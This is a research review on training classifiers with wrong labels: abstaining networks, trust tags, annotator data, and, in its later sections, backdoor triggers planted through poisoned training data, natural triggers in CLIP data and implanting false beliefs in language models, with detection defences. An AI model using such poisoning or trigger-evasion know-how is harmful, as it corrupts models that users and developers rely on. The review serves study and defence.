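Cleaning helped at every noise level, and at the two lower ones it did about as well as perfect cleaning. At 80% noise, about 72 of every 100 photographs had a wrong label, since one random label in ten is correct by chance. The DAC removed 68 of these, but also 7 of the 28 photographs with correct labels. This left 21 correct labels and 4 wrong ones for training the new network, and its accuracy was almost 12 points lower than with perfect cleaning. At 60% noise, 41 correct labels and 3 wrong ones remained, and the gap was only 2.6 points.

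The DAC could not have found the wrong labels from the pixels alone. With 60% of the labels randomised, a photograph of a cat has the label "cat" with probability 0.46 and each other label with probability 0.06. The label entropy is therefore 1.88 nats for every clearly visible cat, whether or not its own label is wrong, and the formula for the best abstention probability gives all of them the same value. The only sign of a wrong label is that it differs from the network's prediction. A new photograph has no label to compare with the prediction, so this training could not teach the DAC which new photographs to reject.

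A prediction can also contradict a correct label if the photograph is hard to classify. This was a bigger problem on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. With 60% of the labels randomised, the DAC removed 77% of the photographs. Only 3% of the remaining labels were wrong, but it had also discarded nearly half of the correctly labelled photographs. Accuracy rose from 55.4% to 57.2%, compared with 69.5% after perfect cleaning. Since so few wrong labels remained, most of the gap probably came from losing correctly labelled photographs.

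On Waterbirds, the same test would tend to discard images of waterbirds on land, which Just Train Twice gives extra weight. Thulasidasan later used the suspect images as unlabelled data in a second stage of training, which keeps the images in use but still discards some correct labels.

Uniformly random errors are also unrealistic, since annotators mostly confuse similar things. Thulasidasan and colleagues therefore also tried swapping the labels of similar classes, such as labelling deer as horses. With a swap probability of 40%, accuracy after cleaning was 89.9% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it was 65.3%, below the 70.8% of a method that was given the swap probabilities. Thulasidasan notes in his thesis that how likely annotators are to confuse two classes generally depends on the individual picture, which these tests don't account for.

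### Labels taken from radiology reports

Hospitals can label X-rays cheaply with a language program that extracts diagnoses from doctors' reports. Developers usually estimate such a program's error rate by checking it on a sample. *Informed Deep Abstaining Classifier* (Schneider, Nowak and colleagues, 2024) uses this estimate as η in the IDAC's penalty, α(η − r)².

For an X-ray with cross-entropy H, this loss favours abstaining more strongly as long as the batch's average abstention probability r satisfies

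r < η + H/(2α).

Suppose η is 5% and the network can only guess whether the patient has the disease, so H is ln 2, or 0.69. The loss then favours abstaining on this X-ray until r reaches about 6.7% with α at 20, or about 40% with α at 1. Schneider and colleagues tried α values of 1, 10 and 20. The noise estimate affects how many X-rays the network abstains on, but H determines which ones. H can be high because a label is wrong or because the case is hard.

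The researchers simulated labelling errors in CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, by swapping 1% to 50% of the labels for an enlarged heart or for fluid around the lungs. They also tested the method on real errors, using 10,000 X-rays from intensive care units at University Hospital Bonn. A language model had extracted the labels for these X-rays from their reports. In earlier checks, the reports disagreed with the images in 4.3% of cases, and the language model's mistakes accounted for a further 1.2%.

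Schneider and colleagues report that the IDAC was more robust to wrong labels than the DAC and several other loss functions, on both the simulated and the real noise. However, the test on real noise used only 187 X-rays labelled by a medical expert, so an accuracy of 90% would have a margin of error of about four points.

These scores do not show whether the IDAC learned to recognise unreliable X-rays. The researchers left out the abstention output during testing because they assumed that the test images, labelled by hand, were all labelled correctly. For CheXpert this hardly matters, since the swaps presumably left no visible sign. The errors in Bonn may have been different. If doctors often overlooked small amounts of fluid, for example, a network could have learned to abstain on X-rays with faint signs of it. To find out, the researchers would have had to leave abstention on and compare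 the rejected X-rays with the others.

### Simulated errors in surgical images

*Generalizing Abstention for Noise-Robust Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* adds abstention to three further loss functions for networks that assign a class to every pixel. The penalty is

α |ln((1 − η)/(1 − q))|,

which is zero when the abstention probability q equals the estimated noise rate η. All the noise was simulated. The researchers shrank or enlarged the labelled regions and switched some class labels at random.

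The table shows the percentage overlap between predicted and true regions at the highest noise level for each collection. The Dice loss measures this kind of overlap directly instead of scoring pixels one by one.

| Loss function | Cataract surgery, no abstention | Cataract surgery, with abstention | Abdominal surgery, no abstention | Abdominal surgery, with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised cross-entropy | 55.7 | 59.5 | 14.1 | 20.0 |
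| Symmetric cross-entropy | 55.1 | 61.3 | 15.3 | 15.9 |
| Dice loss | 61.0 | 66.4 | 14.7 | 18.1 |

Abstention raised the average score in 28 of 36 comparisons, including all 12 at the two highest noise levels of each collection. The benefit was therefore less consistent when fewer labels were wrong.

With generalised cross-entropy and 15% noise in the cataract images, the abstention rate settled at about 15%. The penalty could have produced this match without any information about which labels were wrong. Whenever q is below η, raising it lowers both parts of the loss, so the best q is at least 15% even for a pixel with a correct label. The classification loss for a pixel could not exceed 2 in this setup, so the best q is exactly 15% for every pixel once α passes 1.7, and α rose to 3. If the reported rate is the average of q, as in the IDAC, a network that abstained equally on every pixel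 would match it.

The network could have learned to abstain near the edges of regions, where pixels were more likely to have wrong labels. A map of the pixels on which it abstained might have revealed this, but the study reports only overall rates. The version with Dice loss, which scored highest on the noisy cataract images, cannot abstain only near edges because it has one abstention probability per class for a whole image. The researchers acknowledge that simulated noise is only a stand-in for the ambiguity of clinical annotations, and plan to test the method on real disagreements between annotators.

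### Signs of difficulty in the input

There is evidence from text classification that abstention training can pick up a sign nobody planted. In *Why I'm not Answering*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2020) trained and tested a DAC on about 320,000 cancer pathology reports from Louisiana and Kentucky. One task was to name the part of the body where the cancer began. The cancer registries had given all reports on the same tumour the same label, regardless of each report's content. A report on a lymph node to which breast cancer had spread could therefore be labelled "breast" while containing little about the breast.

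On this task the DAC abstained on 24.5% of the test reports and classified 98.8% of the rest correctly. A plain network was right on 92.0% of all the reports, and on 98.75% of those the DAC kept. As in the smudge experiment, the DAC was useful for finding doubtful cases but no better at classifying the others. This comparison does not show whether discarding the plain network's least confident answers would have worked as well.

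The researchers looked for the words that led to abstention using LIME, which hides random sets of words and measures how the output changes. Among breast cancer reports, words beginning with "metast", such as "metastatic", appeared in 53% of those on which the DAC abstained and 47% of those it classified correctly, so their presence alone was a poor guide to whether it would abstain. But when such a word appeared in an abstained report, LIME identified it as important in 90% of cases, and in 71% of those cases the word counted towards abstention.

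The result was less clear for other cancers. The same words favoured abstention in only 31% of the corresponding lung cancer cases and 36% of the prostate cancer cases. In the rest, they counted against it. Dhaubhadel and colleagues also found that a word such as "lung" could favour abstention when a report discussed several parts of the body. The DAC therefore seems to have learned combinations of words rather than a single word that acts like the smudge.

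These words also differ from the smudge because they are part of the medical case. When a cancer has spread, it can be harder to tell from the report where the cancer began, so abstaining may be sensible even if the registry's label is right. The researchers did not measure how often such labels were wrong, and LIME cannot show this.

Barnes and Barnes meant their climate networks for data without annotation errors. Later conditions are easier to predict from some states of the ocean and atmosphere than from others, so the input can indicate whether a forecast is worth making. In the less predictable states, the recorded outcome is correct but could easily have been different. A network should abstain on new cases of this kind because the same uncertainty affects them. However, Barnes and Barnes tested the idea on artificial data in which they had planted the unpredictable examples.

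### A smudge on every incoming image

Thulasidasan also considered adding a smudge to training photographs on purpose. Every photograph of an unknown object would have the smudge and be labelled for abstention, and a fraction f of the photographs of known objects would have it too. Once the network was in use, a program would add the same smudge to every incoming photograph, so that the network would abstain on objects from unfamiliar classes.

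The probability of abstaining then depends on both the smudge and the object. Suppose the smudge gives the abstention class a score of 4 before the softmax, and a horse in the photograph gives the "horse" class a score of 8, with all other scores at zero. The probability of abstaining is about 2%. If the object is unfamiliar and all ten ordinary classes score zero, the probability is about 85%.

The fraction f must not be too small or too large. If f is zero, the smudge appears only with the abstention label, and the network may reject every photograph it receives. With 50,000 photographs of known objects and 100,000 of other objects, about 95% of the smudged training photographs have the abstention label if f is 10%, and 80% do if f is 50%. If f is 100%, every training photograph has a smudge, so the smudge doesn't help the network predict the label.

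Thulasidasan's only evidence for the idea came from saliency maps for five photographs, two of known objects and three of unfamiliar ones. He gave no detection rates, so these examples show only that the intended behaviour can occur.

He called the approach promising but set it aside, partly because f was hard to choose. A large collection might also contain real smudges, so the developer would have to find a mark that did not interfere with classification. The smudge may be unnecessary anyway, because a mark on every incoming photograph carries no information about any of them. It mainly raises the abstention score, which the network's last layer can already do by adding a constant. The network learns about unfamiliar objects from the training photographs labelled for abstention.

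Thulasidasan's main tests used those photographs without the smudge. He used CIFAR-10 as the known classes and pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar ones, and set the threshold to catch 95% of the house numbers. The network then wrongly rejected 2.0% of the known objects, compared with 4.8% for a similar method without an abstention class. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, the figures were 40.5% and 42.9%. The method worked well on CIFAR-10 without a smudge, but he did not test whether adding one would help on the harder CIFAR-100 task.

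## Tags that mark trustworthy examples: do ordinary networks learn less from marked images?

An ordinary network cannot abstain on marked images, but it might learn less from them than from others. One could test this by training a network on images where a mark goes with bad labels, then adding new training examples with the same mark and measuring how much they change its answers on unmarked images.

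*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test, mostly on language models but also on images.

### Trusted and untrusted definitions

The main experiment used Pythia, a pretrained language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and questions about 4,000 famous people. The researchers replaced the people's names with meaningless aliases such as "xyz". Some training texts paired a question with its answer, such as "What did xyz do?" with "Queen". Others were definitions made up of a tag, an alias and a name, such as "[tag] xyz Cleopatra". The tags were random six-character strings, so they meant nothing to the model at first.

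In the first stage of training, definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other tag always contradicted them. For example, an alias might be defined as Socrates while the answers described somebody who had lived in Britain. The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. The researchers then asked questions about the new aliases and counted how many answers matched the definitions.

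The model gave more such answers when the definition had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it was larger when the researchers asked for the person's name. The training loss on the definitions was almost the same for both tags, so the model had learned to reproduce both kinds of definition about equally well, but it used the untrusted ones less when answering questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning because the first stage changes what the model learns from the second, although nobody designed the training to do so.

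The effect depended on how reliable the tags were. The model did not distinguish between the tags when each was right half the time. But when the trusted tag was right 95% of the time and the untrusted tag was wrong 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the trusted tag more than true ones with the untrusted tag. A reliable tag can therefore also act as a shortcut.

The researchers also used a third tag, which had not appeared in the first stage. When asked for names, the model did better on definitions with this new tag than on those with the trusted one. The researchers could not explain this, and the model did better with the trusted tag when they combined the two stages into one. The two-stage result suggests that the model learned to discount the untrusted tag, but not that it learned to favour the trusted one.

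The effect became noticeable in Pythia models at about one billion parameters. It also appeared weakly in a much smaller model trained from scratch on a puzzle about lists of numbers. In T5, which has a different design, two-stage training produced the effect on the questions about people but not on a second set about films and books.

### Grids of handwritten digits

The researchers built the image version from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each image was a three-by-three grid of digits. A particular combination of nine digits replaced the alias, and a grid of nine labels replaced the name. There are 10⁹ possible combinations.

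In a definition picture, a row of black and white squares along the top served as the tag, and the network had to output all nine labels. A question picture had a thin border around one digit instead of a tag, and the network had to output only the label for that position. As in the language experiment, only definitions with one of the two tags agreed with the answers to the questions. The test was whether the network could answer questions about combinations that had appeared only in definitions.

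The network was a ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network with 28.6 million parameters. It trained for 120,000 steps on batches of 128 pictures, or about 15 million pictures in all. The program assembled each picture from randomly chosen handwritten digits, so the network almost never saw the same picture twice. The test pictures used handwriting that was not in the training set.

The network answered questions about the new combinations much more accurately when their definitions had the reliable tag, though Krasheninnikov and colleagues show the size of the difference only in a graph. The difference appeared when the data included at least 50 labelled combinations, and it grew as they added more. One possible reason is that with only a few combinations, a network gains little from a general rule about the tags and can learn each case separately.

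The puzzle about lists of numbers suggests another condition, which is that the network can't learn everything from the training questions alone. If it can, it doesn't need the definitions, and so doesn't need to distinguish between the tags. When the researchers gave the language model more training questions about each alias, its accuracy on new questions reached 99%, but the definitions no longer made any difference. In the MNIST experiment, the researchers prevented this by leaving one position of each grid out of the training questions.

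The question pictures had no tag, so detecting one could not have changed the network's answers to them. The tag must have affected what the network carried over from the definitions. This is direct evidence that marking an image can change how much its labels influence answers on unmarked images.

This experiment is still quite different from training on photographs with smudges. The false definitions were always false in the same way, so the network could learn them as a second set of facts, whereas random labels have no pattern to learn. Definitions and questions also looked different and required different outputs, which may have made it easier for the network to keep them apart. The researchers trained on all the pictures in one stage, so the network was learning what the tags meant while it learned the new definitions. They consider the two-stage design cleaner.

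A test could train a network on photographs with two marks, one on correctly labelled photographs and the other on randomly labelled ones. The researchers would then add several new classes for each mark, putting the mark on every training photograph and labelling them all correctly. If the network recognised unmarked photographs better for the new classes trained with the reliable mark, the mark would have changed how much the network learned from the training photographs.

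### Three possible explanations

Krasheninnikov and colleagues discuss three explanations, and all their evidence for them comes from language models.

The first concerns gradients. Let g_D be the gradient of the loss on a definition and g_Q the gradient of the loss on a question about the same alias. A small training step of size η on the definition changes the loss on the question by approximately

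−η g_D · g_Q.

If both gradients have length 1, the cosine of the angle between them is 0.3, and η is 0.01, then the loss on the question falls by 0.003. If the gradients are perpendicular, the loss does not change. The researchers measured these angles for new aliases before the model had trained on their definitions. The definition and question gradients were more closely aligned when the definition had the reliable tag.

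By this formula, however, better alignment is almost the same thing as the effect itself, at least for small steps. This leaves unexplained why the first stage aligned one set of gradients more than the other. The researchers suggest that the cause is a known tendency of gradient descent to settle where the gradients of different batches agree, which is stronger when the batches are small. The effect weakened as they increased the batch size and practically disappeared when nearly the whole training set was in one batch. But the model also became less accurate on everything else, so the batch size may have acted in some other way.

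The second explanation is selective retrieval. The model might store definitions with different tags in different places, and learn to use only the trusted ones when it answers. To look for signs of this, the researchers trained a linear classifier to predict, from the model's internal activations during a question, which tag the alias's definition had. The classifier failed when definitions began with the tag but succeeded when they began with the alias, and the model favoured the reliable tag in both cases. The model therefore probably does not need to work out which tag a definition had, but the failed predictions do not rule out that it simply learned to use the place where trusted definitions are stored.

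The third explanation is that the tags came to mean something like "this is true" and "this is false". Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this description helpful, but say they could not have used it to predict the result, because nothing in the training loss rewards the model for treating new definitions differently. They also tried the words "is" and "is not" as tags, without the first stage. The model learned the "is" definitions better when asked for names, but not when asked for facts such as the person's country.

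A later study of language models shows that a plain warning may have little effect. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on invented documents, some of which began with a warning that they were synthetic and meant to make the model believe something false. The models could identify the warning when asked, but still learned the claims. Clear signs of falsehood weakened the implanted beliefs only when the claims were egregious. The tags in the first study had no meaning of their own, but the training data had repeatedly contradicted the definitions that came with one of them. This may be why the tags had an effect when an explicit warning did not, though the two studies differ in many other ways.

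### Telling the network who gave the label

Besides a mark in the picture, information about how it was labelled can suggest that the label is bad. The developer may know who labelled each photograph, how long it took and how experienced that person was. Researchers call this privileged information, meaning data available during training but not when the network classifies new images.

*Transfer and Marginalize* (Collier, Jenatton and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its use with a lazy annotator who gives random labels. Suppose there are ten classes, this annotator labelled a tenth of the photographs, and everyone else labelled theirs correctly. A photograph of a cat then has the label "cat" with probability 0.91 and each other label with probability 0.01, so the label entropy is 0.50 nats. For somebody who knows which annotator gave each label, the average entropy is 0.1 × 2.30, or 0.23 nats.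 The other 0.27 nats come from not knowing who gave the label.

Their method, TRAM, has shared layers that calculate features from the image, followed by two separate outputs, or heads. The first head receives the image features and the annotator data. The second receives only the image features, and it alone classifies new photographs. Both heads learn to predict the training labels, but only the first head's error can change the shared layers.

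This protects the image features in two ways. If the first head has learned that the lazy annotator's labels are random, it can give every class the same probability for that annotator. Its output then no longer depends on the image features, so the error on a wrong label does not change them. If the annotator data are detailed enough to identify individual photographs, the first head can also memorise the wrong labels from those data, which removes the error that would otherwise change the features.

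Collier and colleagues tested TRAM on CIFAR-10H, in which people had relabelled 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. TRAM raised accuracy from 67.0% to 70.1%, and the network was more confident for annotators whose labels were more often right, although the data did not include their accuracy. For a larger test, they relabelled ImageNet with 16 trained networks and a seventeenth "annotator" that gave random labels to a tenth of the photographs. Only 68.3% of the resulting labels were correct. TRAM reached 72.5% accuracy, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary network.

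### When annotator data help

In *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues (2023) examined which kinds of data help networks cope with wrong labels. They published ImageNet-PI, a version of ImageNet in which trained networks again supplied the labels. The annotator data are each network's confidence in its label, its number of parameters and its accuracy. In the high-noise version, only 16.2% of the labels are correct.

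The researchers trained TRAM with the original annotator data and with each of three artificial replacements. The first indicated whether the training label was wrong, and the second was the training label itself. The third, which they call near-optimal, combined the two but included the label only for mislabelled photographs. The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled test photographs.

| Dataset | No annotator data | Original data | Indicator | Training label | Near-optimal |
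|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 55.0% | 64.9% | 63.3% | 38.3% | 67.8% |
| CIFAR-10N | 80.6% | 80.5% | 87.9% | 48.9% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100N | 60.4% | 59.7% | 62.4% | 34.9% | 67.4% |
| ImageNet-PI, high noise | 47.7% | 53.3% | 53.6% | 41.0% | 56.5% |

Giving the first head the training label seriously harmed learning, because the head could predict every label without the picture and the shared layers learned little about images. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues connect this to gradient starvation, which can stop a network from learning about birds once it relies on the background. The near-optimal data offered the same shortcut for only the wrong labels, and gave the best results on all four datasets. A shortcut can therefore be useful if it keeps the network from learning labels it should not learn.

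The original data did not help on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. People had labelled these photographs too, but the published annotator data are averages over batches, which give little information about any one label. The method itself was not the problem, since the indicator raised accuracy on both datasets.

The size of the network also matters. When the researchers enlarged the shared layers too far, the network memorised wrong labels from the images and made less use of the annotator data. Enlarging the head that processes those data had the opposite effect and improved accuracy. Collier and colleagues also found that TRAM gains less when a network is too small to memorise wrong labels, because those labels then do less damage.

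Even meaningless data can improve accuracy. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added a unique list of random numbers to each training photograph's annotator data. The first head could use this list to memorise a wrong label without using the picture. Accuracy rose from 80.5% to 83.9% on CIFAR-10N, but only from 53.3% to 53.9% on ImageNet-PI.

### Is it the information or the architecture?

Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, doubt that such gains come from the privileged information at all. They repeated an experiment by Collier and colleagues in which a small network had to learn a sine curve from data in which 30% of the values were random. TRAM did equally well when they replaced the annotator data with zeros, and an ordinary network caught up with it after longer training. Both ended up fitting the average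 of the good and random values, a flatter curve than the true one. Provodin and colleagues conclude that TRAM's design speeds up learning but does not explain the noise away.

They also found no benefit from TRAM on four real datasets, covering online purchases, heart disease, asteroids, and smoking and drinking. On the smoking and drinking dataset, its accuracy was 66.5%, compared with 69.1% for an ordinary network. However, the privileged information in these datasets was facts such as a customer's clicks or a patient's income, not records of who gave the label. The tests are therefore a good reason to doubt general claims for the method, but they are weaker evidence about label noise in images.

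Replacing the annotator data with zeros is the right control, and an earlier study had already tried something close to it on ImageNet-PI. Wang, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *Pi-DUAL*, describe a network with three parts. A prediction network sees only the image and gives scores f(x). A noise network sees only the annotator data a, and gives scores ε(a). A gate γ(a), between 0 and 1, decides how to combine them:

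(1 − γ(a)) f(x) + γ(a) ε(a).

The method uses only the prediction network on new photographs. The annotator data again include a random identifier for each training photograph. The table compares the method with others and with versions of it that lack one part.

| Method | ImageNet-PI, low noise (51.9% of labels correct) | ImageNet-PI, high noise (16.2% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.2% | 47.2% |
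| TRAM | 69.4% | 54.0% |
| Pi-DUAL | 71.6% | 62.1% |
| Pi-DUAL with random identifiers only | 68.4% | 47.0% |
| Pi-DUAL without the gate | 67.9% | 47.8% |
| Pi-DUAL without the noise network | 71.6% | 62.3% |

With random identifiers alone, Pi-DUAL was no better than ordinary training, so its gain on this dataset came from the annotator information. On CIFAR-10N, however, random identifiers alone raised accuracy from 80.6% to 83.7%, and adding the annotator data raised it only to 84.9%. Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right, depending on how much information the data contain about individual labels.

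ImageNet-PI is a favourable case because its annotators are neural networks that give a confidence level with every label, which few human annotators do.

### Learning less, or putting the error elsewhere

TRAM is meant to absorb wrong labels in a part of the network separate from the image features. With the tagged digit grids, the network had no separate place for the error, and the tag changed how much a definition influenced other answers. The Pi-DUAL results show that this distinction does not always hold in practice.

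On the high-noise version of ImageNet-PI, Pi-DUAL's noise network, which was meant to store the wrong labels, could reproduce only about 0.1% of them, and removing it made no difference. Pi-DUAL worked because its gate reduced how much the prediction network learned from doubtful labels. The gradient that reaches the prediction network's scores contains the factor 1 − γ, where γ is the gate value, so a gate value of 0.97 leaves only 3% of the usual gradient for the same predicted probabilities. The factor 1 − q has the same effect in the deep abstaining classifier.

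Without the noise network, a fully closed gate gives all 1,000 classes the same probability, so the loss is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Closing the gate therefore lowers the loss when the prediction network's average loss on labels with similar annotator data would be higher than that. On CIFAR-10H, which has only ten classes and far fewer photographs, the noise network did fit most of the wrong labels. Removing it lowered accuracy from 71.3% to 59.7%, so in that case the model did need a separate network to fit the wrong labels.

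A visible smudge could partly replace the gate in a plain network, because later layers can learn to ignore the object whenever the smudge is present. The random labels would then have little effect on the features that describe the object. This would fit the earlier result that random labels on blurred photographs mostly harmed performance on blurred photographs. But a smudge that looks the same everywhere resembles the indicator rather than the near-optimal data, because it shows which labels are bad without helping the network memorise them. A large network may still memorise those labels from other details of the pictures.

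Pi-DUAL's gate was good at finding wrong labels in ImageNet-PI. On the high-noise version, it gave a randomly chosen wrong label a higher value than a randomly chosen correct one 98.6% of the time. But the gate does not take the photograph as input, so a correct label loses most of its influence if its annotator data looks unreliable. One picture was correctly labelled "crane", but the gate value was 0.93 and the prediction network classified it as a fire engine.

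## Stickers planted by an attacker: forcing a label or forcing a refusal

In the experiments with smudged photographs and tagged definitions, the researchers chose which labels went with a mark. An attacker who can change part of the training data can do the same, and can later control the network's answers by adding the mark to its inputs. Researchers call such a mark a trigger and the network's hidden response to it a backdoor.

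### A sticker on a stop sign

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who pays someone else to train a network and accepts it if it does well on test images the trainer has never seen. Acting as a dishonest trainer, Gu and colleagues started with 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning). They added copies of some stop signs with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, and labelled the copies as speed limits. The table compares a network trained on the original images with three trained with the added copies, each with a different sticker.

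| Sticker used in training | Accuracy on all clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stickered stop signs classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The honest network still recognised 81.3% of stop signs with the yellow square, so the sticker did not simply hide the sign. The attack also worked outside the dataset. When the researchers put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

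Average accuracy on clean signs fell by less than three points, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by up to 12. A user who checked accuracy for each class might therefore have noticed a problem, but could not have told from this what the problem was.

The sticker is a shortcut that the attacker designs, so they can choose a mark that is easy to detect and always pair it with the same label. A stop sign is evidence against the label "speed limit", so the network can fit the altered pictures only by using the sticker or by memorising each one. The other pictures have no sticker, so the network still has to learn what the signs look like.

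The user's test pictures have no sticker either, so a well-made trigger, unlike the horse tag and the carton watermark, changes the ordinary test score very little.

The label that a trigger forces can also depend on the object. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues put a mark in the corner of handwritten digits and labelled each marked digit as the next one up, so a marked 3 had the label 4. The network gave the attacker's answer on more than 99% of marked test digits, which it could do only by recognising the digit as well as the mark.

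They also gave stickered traffic signs a random wrong label. Accuracy on stickered signs was 1.3%, far below the 33% expected from guessing among three classes. The network had evidently learned to avoid the sign's real class when the sticker was present. In the smudge experiment the random labels included the correct one, so avoiding the correct class would not have helped a network. Both results show that a network can learn how a mark changes the relation between object and label, if the change follows a rule.

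### Everyday objects as triggers

A trigger can be an ordinary object instead of an artefact, and it can work even when the training labels are correct. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Networks trained on these pictures were more likely to answer "cat" when a picture of something else contained a hat.

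An attacker may not have to change the training data. The horse tag, for example, already worked like a trigger. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 ordinary models from the internet and reported 315 natural backdoors, meaning weaknesses that an attacker could exploit in the same way as planted ones.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found a likely case in CC3M, a public collection of captioned web pictures. Similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, appeared 798 times and made up about 0.03% of the collection. They searched for a small pattern that would make a CLIP model choose this caption. On ImageNet test pictures, the pattern succeeded 92.4% of the time with their own model and 98.9% with a public one. The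 search optimises the pattern for this result, so a high success rate alone does not show that the cake pictures are responsible. Running the same search on ordinary captions would show whether this one was unusually easy to trigger.

*Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "natural" differently. It was meant to save researchers the work of photographing objects together with physical triggers. Its program builds a graph in which each point is a kind of object in a dataset, and joins two points if those objects appear in the same pictures. An object with many strong connections, such as jeans, is a good candidate for a trigger.

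The public datasets supplied only the pictures, so the researchers had to change the labels themselves. They relabelled pictures in which the trigger appeared beside another object, so that relabelled pictures made up 20% of the training data. With triggers from Open Images, the networks gave the chosen wrong label to 68% of test pictures containing the trigger. Their accuracy on other pictures was 72%, compared with 79% without the attack. These triggers were less reliable than the stickers, perhaps because jeans vary more in appearance and in how much of the picture they fill.

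### Patterns that prevent learning

People who do not want companies to train on their photographs can use a similar method. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) add noise to each photograph before its owner publishes it, but keep the label correct. The noise changes each pixel value by at most 8/255, about 3% of the full range, so a person doesn't notice it.

The researchers choose the noise to make the photograph as easy as possible for a network to classify. In symbols, they solve

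min over θ of E[min over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)],

where θ stands for the parameters of the network f, δ for the noise, x for the photograph, y for its label and L for the loss. Once a network can predict the label confidently from the noise, it learns little more about the object. This is gradient starvation on purpose.

On CIFAR-10, noise calculated separately for every training photograph reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test pictures from 94.8% to 19.9%, and one noise pattern per class reduced it to 16.4%. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, 2021) found that the separate patterns are also connected with the labels, although the researchers who tested them had seen no obvious connection and thought the two versions worked differently. For several such methods, a simple linear rule could predict the label almost perfectly from the noise alone. Artificial noise designed only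 to make the label predictable in this way was just as effective, which is good evidence that the noise works as a shortcut.

A visible or hidden mark can therefore make a network learn less about the objects in marked photographs. But this happens because the mark predicts the label, unlike the smudge, which was paired with random labels. Training on the marked photographs may also be worse than leaving them out. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), a network trained on the clean half of a dataset reached 91.2% accuracy. Adding unlearnable photographs to that half reduced accuracy to 69.7%.

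The protection is much weaker against a network that already recognises objects. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) reports that pretrained networks reached substantially higher accuracy on unlearnable data than networks trained from scratch. The pretrained networks' parameters also changed about as much as they did on clean photographs, so these networks were still learning from the pictures. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) points out that most earlier tests trained networks from scratch, while anyone using photographs without permission is likely to start from a pretrained one. The early results therefore overstate the protection a person could expect.

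### Searching for a trigger

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no method can detect triggers without assuming something about the data or the attack. A hat on a cat might be an attacker's work or a coincidence, and the training set can look the same in both cases. The main families of defence differ in what they assume.

One family searches a finished network for a small pattern that moves all images to one class. Neural Cleanse, the best-known example, changes each image x to

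x′ = m ⊙ Δ + (1 − m) ⊙ x,

where Δ is the pattern and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The mask m is 1 where the pattern replaces the image and 0 where the image stays as it was. For each class, the program looks for the smallest change that makes the network give that class as its answer. Turning every traffic sign into a speed limit should normally require changes to much of the picture. If a patch in one corner is enough, the class probably has a trigger.

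This method assumes that the trigger is small, looks much the same in every picture and leads to a single class. In Wenger and colleagues' tests, it identified the attacker's class in only 16% of the networks whose triggers were everyday objects. Tao and colleagues found that scanners designed for planted triggers could detect at most 65 of their 315 natural triggers. A mark that appears with random labels should also go undetected, because it favours no class.

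TrojAI, a US government research programme on hidden triggers, tested detection methods in a series of rounds with different kinds of model. Its *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) says that trigger searches performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds. They had difficulty when several triggers led to the same label or when a trigger resembled harmless patterns in the data, and they often needed a lot of computation and careful tuning. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, also describes attacks designed to evade these searches.

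*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) proposes a way to search CLIP models for planted triggers and reports better results than Neural Cleanse, which took six hours. It checks how often the recovered pattern works and how easily the search found it. In a test with three kinds of trigger, it correctly separated the altered models from the clean ones. It recommends using at least 1,000 pictures for the search, because with only 100 the recovered pattern's success rate fell by 50 to 60%.

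### Looking for a separate cluster

The other family examines the training images. Suppose a network labels both real speed-limit signs and stop signs with a sticker as "speed limit". It uses different features for the two kinds of image, so its internal activations may differ. Activation clustering takes all the images with one label, reduces their activations to a few dimensions and divides the images into two groups. If one group consists of planted images, the developer can delete it and retrain the network. SpRAy found the horse tag similarly, by grouping saliency maps.

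Activation clustering assumes that planted and ordinary images form separate groups. Wenger and colleagues found that it identified only 9.7% of the relabelled pictures. Another method, spectral signatures, identified 65%, but retraining without the flagged pictures reduced the attack's success by only 4% on average. This small reduction is not very surprising, because the relabelled pictures had made up 20% of the training data, so the 35% of them that were missed still equalled 7% of the original set.

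*Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (2025) describes an attack in which no separate cluster formed. This shows that an attack can succeed without producing a visible cluster, but the data came from sensors, so the result does not establish how often the method fails on images.

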